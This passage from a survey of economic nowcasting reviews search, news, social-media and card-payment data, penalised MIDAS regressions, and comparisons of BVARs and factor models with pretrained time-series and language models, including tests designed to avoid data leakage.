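| 5 | first survey | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 9 | second survey | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| 11 | industrial production | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 13 | third survey | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.29 |

In the calm years of 2014–2016, search data improved the nowcast slightly until industrial production figures came out, then made it slightly worse. In 2017–2018, when growth slowed unexpectedly, search data roughly halved the error even at the end of the quarter. In an earlier version of the paper, Ferrara and Simoni found that the benefit came mainly in the first four weeks of the quarter.

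The gains in 2017–2018 are probably larger than those to expect in other periods. The period has only eight quarters, and the official data consist of just two series. For Germany in 2014–2016, the error without search data rose from 0.29 to 0.43 when the third survey arrived. New data should not make a sound benchmark that much worse. Ferrara and Simoni also tried 22 official series for the euro area, which generally didn't improve the nowcasts in 2014–2016 but did in several weeks of 2017–2018.

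Ferrara and Simoni conclude that search data are more informative than official data in recessions. The euro area results support this conclusion better than the US results do. In week 5 of the recession quarters, predictions of US growth had an error of 0.84 using official data alone and 0.97 using search data alone. At the end of the quarter, the errors were 0.78 and 1.22.

### Newspaper text

The simplest way to turn articles into numbers is to use a word list. Each word has a score, such as −1 for "crisis" and +1 for "recovery", and an article's score is the average over its words. The euro-area indices described in SUERF's *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy* count positive and negative articles instead. If 40 of a day's 300 relevant articles about a country are positive and 70 are negative, the day's score is (40 − 70)/300 = −0.10.

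Some newspapers are gloomier than others, so a change in the mix of articles can look like a change in the economy. Suppose one paper's articles normally score −0.2 and another's score 0. If the first paper's share of the articles rises from half to 80%, the average falls from −0.10 to −0.16 without any change in tone. A daily US index, which *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (2026) analyses, corrects for this with the regression

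$$s_a = f_t + g_{m} + \varepsilon_a$$

where $s_a$ is the score of article *a*, $f_t$ is the effect of the day and $g_m$ is the usual score for that newspaper and type of article. The day effects form the index. By month, its correlation with the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment is 0.59, and up to 0.74 after 2005. A daily index that partly reproduces a survey is most valuable before the survey comes out.

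Word lists also misclassify simple sentences. "Unemployment fell" is good news, but "fell" usually counts as negative. Babii and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that scores only the words grammatically linked to a chosen topic. They applied it to about 2.5 million articles from *The Economist*, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* and built daily indicators of news about the economy, employment and inflation for each of 19 countries.

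*Topic models* identify groups of words that often appear in the same articles, such as "oil", "barrel" and "OPEC", without starting from a word list. They also estimate how much of each article belongs to each group, or topic. The daily share of each topic, sometimes multiplied by the tone of its articles, becomes a series. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2022) built such series from 22.5 million Dow Jones articles, compared them with FRED-MD, and found that the news contained additional information, especially about US consumption.

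Language models can score text without a special dictionary. In *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025) collected posts from 2012 to 2023 in the largest Europe-related community on Reddit. They kept 4,825 posts about inflation and 1,934 about unemployment. They used the language model Llama 3 to classify each post as signalling a rise in inflation or unemployment, a fall or neither.

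To check the answers, Boss and colleagues labelled a tenth of the posts by hand. They measured agreement with the F1 score, averaged over the three labels. For the "up" label, this score combines the share of a model's "up" labels that are right with the share of true "up" posts that it labels correctly. The language model scored about 0.71 for inflation and 0.75 for unemployment. Two word lists scored between 0.29 and 0.34, about what random guessing would achieve with three equally common labels.

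Each post is labelled using the average of its own signal and those of its replies. If a post signals "up" (+1) and its four replies are "down", "down", "down" and neutral, the average is (1 − 3)/5 = −0.4, and the post may be labelled "down". The indicator is the daily sum of these labels. Relative to other sentiment indicators and financial data, it reduced nowcast errors by amounts ranging from 5 percentage points for youth unemployment to 13 points for food price inflation.

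A language model can also extract more from a source that forecasters already use. In *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT* (2025), de Bondt and Sun used ChatGPT to score the press releases of the purchasing managers' survey, whose headline index is a standard input to nowcasting models. The scores improved euro-area nowcasts beyond the European Central Bank's staff projections. According to the literature review in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), the improvement over benchmarks with hard data was about 20%. The gain over the staff projections is more impressive, because hard data come out late and benchmarks that rely on them are easier to beat.

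In tests on old text, a language model's labels may reflect events that happened after the text was written. Word lists largely avoid this problem. Llama 3 came out in 2024, after the last of the Reddit posts, so its training data may have included articles about the inflation of 2022. Those articles could influence how it labels a post from 2021.

### Card payments and weekly indices

Card payments have a more direct link to GDP than searches or news, because they are part of consumer spending. To turn them into a series, a forecaster still has to add up the transactions, adjust for weekends, holidays and price changes, and allow for the shift from cash to cards. For example, if total spending grows by 2% in a year while the share paid by card rises from 50% to 53%, card spending grows by about 8%.

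In *Nowcasting GDP with electronic payments data*, published by the European Central Bank, Galbraith and Tkacz (2015) tested data on Canadian debit card, credit card and cheque payments alongside standard indicators. They nowcast each quarter's GDP growth repeatedly over five months, and the error fell by about 65% between the first nowcast and the last. Most of that fall came from new data arriving as usual. The payments data seemed to help mainly at the beginning of the quarter, and debit card data helped most.

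Some researchers combine daily and weekly records into an index of economic activity. The best-known is the Weekly Economic Index of Lewis, Mertens and Stock, which summarises weekly US series. Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues describe it as using the same scale as four-quarter GDP growth. They also cite Chan and colleagues' concern that weekly series alone mostly reflect particular sectors, so their own index for Ecuador adds monthly and quarterly data.

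It also replaces calendar weeks with "pseudo-weeks", which divide every month into days 1–7, 8–14, 15–21 and 22 to the end of the month. Every quarter then has twelve pseudo-weeks, so the equations that link weeks to quarters never change. The fourth pseudo-week is usually longer, but comparing it with the same pseudo-week a year earlier mostly removes the effect of the extra days. February in a leap year is an exception, because a sum over eight days instead of seven is 14% larger even if the daily values are the same.

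Daily data can be published late. Ecuador's imports and exports are recorded by day, but the authorities publish them about 45 days later, so they help to date a downturn afterwards but do little to speed up a nowcast. New company registrations come out after a week, while GDP takes about 105 days. Fast unofficial data should be more useful in a country with such a long GDP delay than in the United States, where GDP comes out after about four weeks.

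### Early in the quarter and in crises

Studies find fairly consistently that these data help most early in the quarter. In *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz translated articles from 15 European newspapers into English and tested daily sentiment scores in real time. They found the text most useful before other indicators were available. The 2021 version of the study (Saiz, Ashwin and Kalamara) places the main benefit in the first half of the quarter.

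The formula for revising a factor-model nowcast gives more weight to early releases. A sudden crisis also increases the weight of new data because it makes the factor estimate less certain. Suppose a news index has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 0.4, and a one-unit rise in the factor raises GDP by 0.8. If a crisis raises the variance of the error in the factor estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, the weight of the index in the GDP nowcast rises from 0.16 to 0.40.

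By this reasoning, text and search data should also be most useful in crises, and some results support this. In *Making text count*, Kalamara and colleagues (2022) used text from three popular newspapers to forecast UK growth, inflation and unemployment, and the text improved the forecasts mainly in periods of stress. Choi and Varian's improvements for car sales and benefit claims also came mainly in such periods.

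Babii and colleagues' real-time nowcasts for the euro area do not. Their combined MIDAS nowcasts had these root mean squared errors with and without news, relative to a benchmark:

| Time of nowcast | With news, 2016–2019 | Without news, 2016–2019 | With news, 2016–2022 | Without news, 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before quarter's end | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| One month before | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.815 | 0.832 |
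| End of quarter | 0.733 | 0.773 | 0.717 | 0.725 |

News reduced the errors by 4% to 7% before the pandemic, with the largest gain at the earliest date. Over the whole period, which the pandemic dominates, it reduced them by only 1% to 2%. The formula treats the relationship between news and output as constant, but it probably changed in 2020. Output fell by more than a tenth in one quarter, while average tone is measured on a scale from −1 to 1, which limits how far it can fall, so a fast indicator can show that a crisis has begun without showing how severe it is.

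### Short histories and hindsight

Google's search data begin in 2004, so after calculating growth rates and allowing for the delay in publishing GDP, Ferrara and Simoni had only about ten quarters of data for their first recession nowcast. With 1,776 candidate series, some will fit ten quarters almost perfectly by chance.

Longer samples reduce this danger but don't remove it. Choi and Varian used a spike-and-slab regression to pick search categories that predict consumer confidence in Australia, and it selected "Crime & Justice". They had no explanation for this and warned that the correlation might not last.

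Researchers also choose how to build an indicator. Boss and colleagues constructed 120 versions of each Reddit indicator, with different rules for votes and smoothing, and compared them on the test data. If all 120 were useless and independent of one another, and chance moved each one's measured error by about 3% either way, the best would seem nearly 8% better than the benchmark. The effect is smaller here because the versions resemble one another, but some of the reported gain may come from choosing among them on the test data.

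The meaning of a series can change too. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, predicted more than twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in early 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) attributed the failure partly to changes in Google's search engine, which altered what people searched for. News indices have a similar problem because newspapers change their style and choice of subjects over the decades.

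These results are difficult to check because access to the data is limited. Ferrara and Simoni received their data through the European Central Bank, while Babii and colleagues used a commercial news archive. Banks and card companies own most payments data. An institution that uses such a series in its regular nowcast also depends on the owner to keep supplying it.

### Putting daily series into a model

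The easiest way to add a daily series to a BVAR or factor model is to average it by month. This helps at the ragged edge because the current month's average is already partly known. A model can also run at weekly frequency and treat monthly and quarterly series as having mostly missing values, as Chan and colleagues' BVAR and the factor model for Ecuador do.

Neither BVARs nor factor models work well with hundreds of noisy series. A BVAR predicts each variable from the past values of all its variables, so 1,776 search series would need more than three million coefficients for each lag. In a factor model, the strongest common movement among search categories may reflect how people use Google and have little connection to the business cycle.

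Penalised MIDAS regressions avoid both problems because they predict only GDP. Like the MIDAS regressions described earlier, they restrict the weights on past days to a smooth curve. Here the curve is a sum of fixed shapes $\psi$, such as a constant, a straight line and a parabola:

$$w_k = b_0\psi_0(k) + b_1\psi_1(k) + b_2\psi_2(k)$$

Six daily news series with 90 days each would need 540 separate coefficients, but with three shapes per series they need only 18. Because the shapes are fixed, the model remains an ordinary linear regression in the *b* coefficients, and the forecaster can add a lasso-type penalty. Babii and colleagues use the *sparse-group lasso*:

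$$\nu\left[a\sum_j |b_j| + (1-a)\sum_G \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j\in G} b_j^2}\right]$$

Each group *G* contains the coefficients of one series, ν sets the strength of the penalty, and *a* lies between 0 and 1. The first part can remove single coefficients and the second can remove a whole series. With *a* = 0.5 and ν = 1, the penalty on coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 if they belong to the same series and 0.7 if they belong to different ones. The penalty therefore favours using several coefficients from one series over spreading them across several series.

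One could also apply the penalty directly to all 540 daily coefficients, but Babii and colleagues say this typically gives worse predictions. They also cite their earlier US study (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2022), in which penalised MIDAS regressions outperformed dynamic factor models on the same data.

A central bank that also needs forecasts or scenarios for other variables could use the MIDAS nowcast as an outside estimate in its BVAR, for example through entropic tilting.

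## Pretrained time-series models and language models as rivals

The newest rivals to BVARs and factor models are neural networks trained before they are applied to a particular forecasting problem. A *time series foundation model* forecasts a series from its past values. A language model with web search gathers news and statistics and gives its nowcast as text. In tests designed to rule out hindsight, the best foundation model forecast slightly better than a large BVAR or a factor model, and the best language model was about as accurate as professional economists.

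### How a pretrained model forecasts

A forecaster can fit a separate model to each series, as with an autoregression, or one model to a whole dataset, as with a BVAR. Guerron (2026), in the conference slides *Chronos-2*, contrasts both approaches with training a single model on a large collection of series and then applying it to new ones. Forecasts made without further fitting are called *zero-shot*.

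Amazon's Chronos-2 is one of the strongest such models and has 120 million parameters. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it produces a forecast:

1. It puts all the series on a common scale, using their past values, and marks any missing figures.
2. It cuts each series into short stretches called *patches*, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
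3. It combines the patches using *attention*, which computes from the data how much weight each patch should get. Some layers do this across time within one series, and others across related series at the same date.
4. It converts the result into quantiles of the future values, such as the level that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time.

Patches save computing time because attention compares every item with every other. Ten years of monthly data require 14,400 comparisons if each month is a separate item, but only 100 if the months are grouped into ten patches of 12. Carriero and colleagues object that patching discards movements within a patch, such as the exact month of a turning point. That seems overstated, since the network receives every value in the patch, though it may lose some detail when it condenses them.

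The developers train the network by adjusting its parameters to reduce a penalty on its forecasts. For the quantile with probability τ, the usual penalty is

$$\text{loss}_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \geq q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the forecast quantile and $y$ the outcome. With τ = 0.9, an outcome 0.5 points above the forecast costs 0.45, while one 0.5 points below costs only 0.05. The average penalty is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below $q$.

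Much of the training data can be simulated. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on real and simulated single series, and on simulated groups of related series. Some of these groups came from VARs with randomly drawn links between the variables.

Training on simulated data is much like choosing a prior. In the earlier building-permits example, the prior shrank a least-squares coefficient of 0.40 to 0.08. Suppose a developer simulates millions of datasets, drawing each true coefficient from that prior. Among the datasets with the same least-squares result, the true coefficients also average 0.08, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error uses that value. A large enough network trained on these datasets would come close to the Bayesian answer without calculating a posterior. In this sense, a foundation model's training collection is its prior, and it is much harder to inspect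 than a BVAR's λ.

### Two kinds of leak

Testing a pretrained model on past data is difficult because its training data may contain information that no forecaster had at the time. This problem, called *data leakage*, takes two forms in macroeconomics.

One problem is that a pretrained model may have been trained on the outcomes it is meant to forecast. A model trained in 2024 that "forecasts" 2009 employment from data up to 2008, for example, may have had the 2009 figures in its training data. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, point out that many FRED-MD series are listed in the training data of three of the foundation models they tested.

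The other problem is training on revised figures. A model trained only on final figures learns relationships in cleaner data than a forecaster has in real time. Removing the forecast period from the training data does not solve this, because figures for earlier years may include revisions made after the forecast date.

Carriero and colleagues tested how much hindsight could help by estimating two traditional models, a BVAR and a factor model, on data through 2022 and then evaluating them on 1985–2019. With hindsight, both models beat a simple autoregression for most series at every horizon. They also clearly beat the foundation models, which had been about as accurate as they were without it. The experiment probably exaggerates how much leaked data helps foundation models. With 120 variables and six lags, each BVAR equation has 721 coefficients and can fit its own sample very closely, whereas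 a foundation model has to fit a huge collection of unrelated series at the same time.

### How MACROCAST avoids them

The same three economists built MACROCAST to prevent both leaks. It has only one million parameters, so they could afford to retrain it for every past data vintage. In place of attention, it uses a recurrent network, which goes through the data month by month and updates a summary of the past:

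$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest data and $H_t$ is the summary, or *state*. A Kalman filter also updates a state each month, but in a standard factor model the weight on a new figure does not depend on how extreme the figure is. In MACROCAST, $A$ and $B$ depend on the data. Suppose the old state is 1.0, with a weight of 0.8 on the old state and 0.2 on the new value. A typical new value of 2.0 gives a new state of 1.2, but a value of 30 would give 6.8. For such an extreme value, the network could instead use weights of 1 and 0, which would leave the state at 1.0.

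Training has two stages. The first uses about ten million simulated series unrelated to any actual economy. They include series with trends, cycles, sudden steps or spikes, and series that return to a shifting average. This stage took 28 hours on one graphics processor and needs to be done only once.

The second stage, *fine-tuning*, adapts the network to macroeconomic data. For each vintage, Carriero and colleagues estimated several standard models on the data available that month and used them to simulate new datasets, each 400 months long:

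| Source of the datasets | Number per vintage |
|---|---|
| Resampled stretches of the vintage itself | 900 |
| Separate autoregressions for each series | 400 |
| Factor model with up to three factors | 300 |
| Small BVARs for groups of similar series | 300 |
| BVAR with all the series | 200 |

MACROCAST therefore derives partly from the models it competes with. The largest group contains real data, cut into stretches of two to eight years and joined in random order. Carriero and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the model never trains on actual releases, but these data come from the same vintage, so they create no leak.

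Fine-tuning takes nine minutes per vintage, and the whole update takes less than 45 minutes. At each step, the program picks 240 months and between 32 and 126 variables from one of the datasets. It shuffles the variables so that the network cannot rely on their position in the dataset, and adds a little noise to imitate measurement errors and revisions.

The design still involves some hindsight. The researchers who chose the simulated spikes and sudden shifts already knew about 2008 and 2020. The rules for converting each series to changes or growth rates also come from a study that used revised data, as Carriero and colleagues acknowledge. These choices reveal far less than the outcomes themselves would, but the gains in accuracy are small enough that even a little hindsight could matter.

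### The real-time test

Carriero and colleagues forecast 123 monthly US series, using the vintage available each month from August 1999 to December 2024. They measured errors against the figures published about six months after the month being forecast. The benchmark is an AR(1), which predicts each series from its own latest value. The table shows the median relative root mean squared error across the series:

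| Model | Current month | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

Moirai2-Small is a foundation model from the software company Salesforce. All the differences are small. One month ahead, MACROCAST's typical error is 3% below the benchmark's and 2% below the BVAR's. These gains are much smaller than those reported for large BVARs over 1971–2003, but those were measured against a weaker benchmark.

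MACROCAST's advantage is clearer in the number of series it forecasts well. It beat the AR(1) for 86% of series one month ahead and about 75% a year ahead. Over the same horizons, the BVAR's share fell from 53% to 17%. MACROCAST also rarely did much worse than the benchmark, whereas about a quarter of the BVAR's and factor model's relative errors were above 1.10 a year ahead.

The ranking changes from one variable to another:

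| Series and months ahead | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Employment, 6 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.849 |
| Employment, 12 | 1.042 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Unemployment rate, 1 | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Unemployment rate, 6 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 1.007 | 0.992 |
| Unemployment rate, 12 | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
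| Federal funds rate, 1 | 1.557 | 1.576 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 | 1.126 | 1.038 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

MACROCAST's squared error is 24% lower than the BVAR's for employment one month ahead, but the BVAR's is 28% lower than MACROCAST's for unemployment. The BVAR also gave the best estimate of industrial production for the current month, with a relative error of 0.919 against 0.952 for MACROCAST.

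MACROCAST did best around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. In calm years the AR(1) was hard to beat. MACROCAST did clearly worse than the benchmark on the federal funds rate in 2022–2023, when the Federal Reserve raised the rate steadily.

#### How strong were the BVAR and the factor model?

The BVAR had six lags of all the available series, a conjugate Minnesota prior, and the sum-of-coefficients and initial-observation priors. Carriero and colleagues chose the prior tightness by maximising the marginal likelihood. The factor model used up to eight factors, chosen with a statistical criterion, and a separate regression for each horizon. Both are reasonable, standard versions, but several choices put them at a disadvantage, especially the BVAR.

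The pandemic is probably the most important caveat. Carriero and colleagues exclude forecasts for January to June 2020 from their results, but they describe no adjustment for those months in estimation. Their BVAR has constant variance, so without one of the remedies described earlier, those months could distort its forecasts for the following years.

Their other comparison, which ends in 2019, is consistent with this explanation. There, a BVAR with the same lags and priors had median relative errors of 0.970 three months ahead and 0.999 a year ahead, compared with 1.017 and 1.029 in the real-time test. But that comparison also used revised data and started in 1985, so the pandemic may not account for the whole difference.

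The BVAR also used changes or growth rates for most series, although its two additional priors were designed for levels. Carriero and colleagues attribute the BVAR's poor interest-rate forecasts to converting the data from levels. In the 2010 experiment, a BVAR in levels with the sum-of-coefficients prior beat a random walk for the federal funds rate.

The test also doesn't use the mixed-frequency methods that make BVARs suitable for nowcasting. If a series was published a month later than the others, Carriero and colleagues filled the gap by repeating its latest value. They forecast only monthly series, so the test cannot show whether MACROCAST would nowcast GDP better than a BVAR or a factor model.

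### Chronos-2, hybrids and the housing crash

The comparison ending in 2019 covers more foundation models, but without MACROCAST's protection against leaks. In its August 2026 version, Carriero and colleagues forecast 120 US series from 1985 to 2019. The table gives median relative errors, again compared with an AR(1), and the largest relative error for any single series one month ahead:

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
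|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| BVAR and TimesFM | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 1.150 |
| Moirai-large | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| BVAR and Moirai-large | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 1.139 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
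| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.101 |

Other foundation models did worse than Google's TimesFM, and Lag-Llama's error for one series was more than seven times the benchmark's. Regression trees and a small neural network fitted only to the economic data were also generally less accurate than the BVAR, so allowing for nonlinear effects was not enough to improve the forecasts.

The two rows that combine a BVAR with a foundation model are *hybrids*. The foundation model predicts the BVAR's next error from its past errors, and this prediction is added to the BVAR's forecast. If the BVAR predicts growth of 0.2% but its recent forecasts have been about 0.1 percentage points too low, the hybrid forecast might be 0.3%.

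The hybrids nearly always had lower median errors than either of their parts, and they avoided the foundation models' worst mistakes. Carriero and colleagues conclude that the hybrids give the most accurate and robust forecasts. Their results for Chronos-2 contradict this, since it had a lower median error than either hybrid at every horizon and a smaller worst error one month ahead. Chronos-2 may have benefited more from hindsight, but the models in the hybrids could have benefited from it too.

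They explain the hybrids' success by saying that the errors of BVARs and foundation models are nearly unrelated at short horizons. However, the correlations they report, 0.07 for the BVAR and TimesFM and 0.52 for the BVAR and Chronos, measure whether the models do well on the same series. Two models can do well on different series and still miss in the same direction every month. The correlation of their errors over time would be better evidence, because it determines the gain from averaging.

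The housing results show why leakage matters. For housing series a year ahead, TimesFM had a median relative error of 0.555, mainly because it predicted the collapse of 2007–2009. Training data from after the collapse could produce this result. In the real-time test, Chronos-2 had a median error of 0.762 for housing, compared with 0.921 for MACROCAST, which could not have benefited from leakage. Leakage may account for part of the gap, but Chronos-2 is also 120 times as large and may be better at forecasting long housing cycles.

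Carriero and colleagues also summarise a May 2026 working paper by Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, who compared Chronos-2 with small, medium and large BVARs on FRED-MD data. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially in crises. Fine-tuning it on a short macroeconomic sample usually made it worse, probably because it overfitted. Guerron-Quintana is also a co-author of Chronos-2, and the comparison does not rule out either kind of leak.

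The same caution applies to BISTRO, a foundation model that the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, fine-tuned on its own macroeconomic data and introduced in March 2026. BISTRO correctly predicted that the inflation surge of 2021 would last, but this is a single episode, and Carriero and colleagues count it among the models that do not exclude both leaks.

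Carriero and colleagues also found little improvement from fine-tuning TimesFM and Moirai. MACROCAST's simulated datasets may avoid the problem of adapting to a short sample, but no results are reported for MACROCAST without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the simulated BVARs and factor models contribute.

Most of this evidence concerns central forecasts. MACROCAST and Chronos-2 both produce quantiles, but Carriero and colleagues did not test those quantiles. Separate quantiles for output and inflation also do not give the probability that output will fall while inflation rises, which a BVAR can calculate from its joint forecast distribution.

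### Language models as nowcasters

General-purpose language models have a worse leakage problem, because past GDP and inflation figures appear all over the web. In one study, a language model prompted for inflation forecasts beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons, but it may have memorised some of the outcomes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, avoided this by collecting nowcasts before the official figures existed. Their test, LiveMacroEval, covers 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, employment and home sales. They gave four language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) web search and asked each for a new nowcast every hour, from the last week of the month in question until the official figure came out. The results cover figures for November 2025 to March 2026.

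The main comparison is with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists. To combine the 16 indicators, Zhao and colleagues converted each nowcast into a prediction of how US share prices would move when the official figure came out. The score is

$$\frac{SS_{cons} - SS_{model}}{SS_{cons} + SS_{model}}$$

where each *SS* is the sum of squared errors in predicting these movements. The consensus always predicts no movement, because investors have already taken it into account. A positive score means that the language model did better.

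Suppose economists expect inflation of 3.0% and the language model predicts 3.1%. If past surprises of that size lowered share prices by 0.4%, the model's nowcast implies a fall of 0.4%. If prices actually fall by 0.5%, the squared errors are 0.01 for the model and 0.25 for the consensus, and the score is 0.92. If prices rise by 0.1%, the score is −0.92, even if inflation was exactly 3.1%. The score gives more weight to the figures that matter most to investors, but it also adds noise unrelated to the nowcast's accuracy.

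GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie with the consensus, and the other three scored somewhat lower. The language models generally did better than economists on production and housing and worse on spending and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption accounted for 87% of their average shortfall.

GPT-5 does not seem to have tied with the economists by copying them. Across all four models, the median distance between the final nowcast and the consensus was 0.42 times the typical size of a surprise, and the gap did not close as the release approached.

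In early April, GPT-5's nowcast of annual consumer price inflation for March was about 2.7%. It jumped to about 3% on 8 April, the day a report showed falling petrol stocks and the Federal Reserve released minutes that mentioned inflation risks. The official figure two days later was 3.3%. GPT-5's nowcasts of first-quarter GDP growth were between 2.1% and 2.3% shortly before the first official figure of 2.0%.

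Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets on prediction markets. For GDP, only the New York Fed's factor model earned more than the best language models, and three of the four language models beat GDPNow. For consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four. These results are much weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. For example, GPT-5's 1,423 bets on GDP in the March window all depended on the same official figure.

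GPT-5's written explanations for later nowcasts show another weakness. Zhao and colleagues recomputed 652 of its calculations and found 93% correct, but a calculation can have the right arithmetic and still get the economics wrong. In one example, GPT-5 started from first-quarter GDP of $24,066 billion and expected growth at an annual rate of 1.3%. It added the full 1.3% to get $24,379 billion for the second quarter, although growth at that rate adds only about 0.3% in a quarter, which gives $24,144 billion. It then made what it called a modest reduction to $24,050 billion, which implies that GDP would fall.

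#### Shrinkage again

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested three setups of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a plain prompt, the model scored −0.080. Adding a financial-analysis tool raised the score to −0.055, but the difference was not statistically significant. The third setup, in which one copy of the model researched the nowcast and another independently checked it, scored 0.020.

The team stayed much closer to the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.26 times the typical past surprise, compared with 0.97 for the plain prompt and 0.62 for the actual surprises. It also got the direction right in 54% of cases, compared with 38% for the plain prompt.

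Staying close to the consensus helps for the same reason that shrinkage helps in a BVAR. Suppose every surprise is of size 1 and a forecaster gets the direction right 60% of the time. Predicting surprises of full size gives an average squared error of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6, while predicting no surprise gives 1. Predicting surprises of size 0.2 gives 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96. A weak signal can therefore improve on the consensus, but only if the forecaster shrinks it heavily.

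Two months of releases are too few to show that the team's 54% was more than luck. Both rounds of the test also used 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced with much more capable ones, so the scores probably understate what current language models can do.
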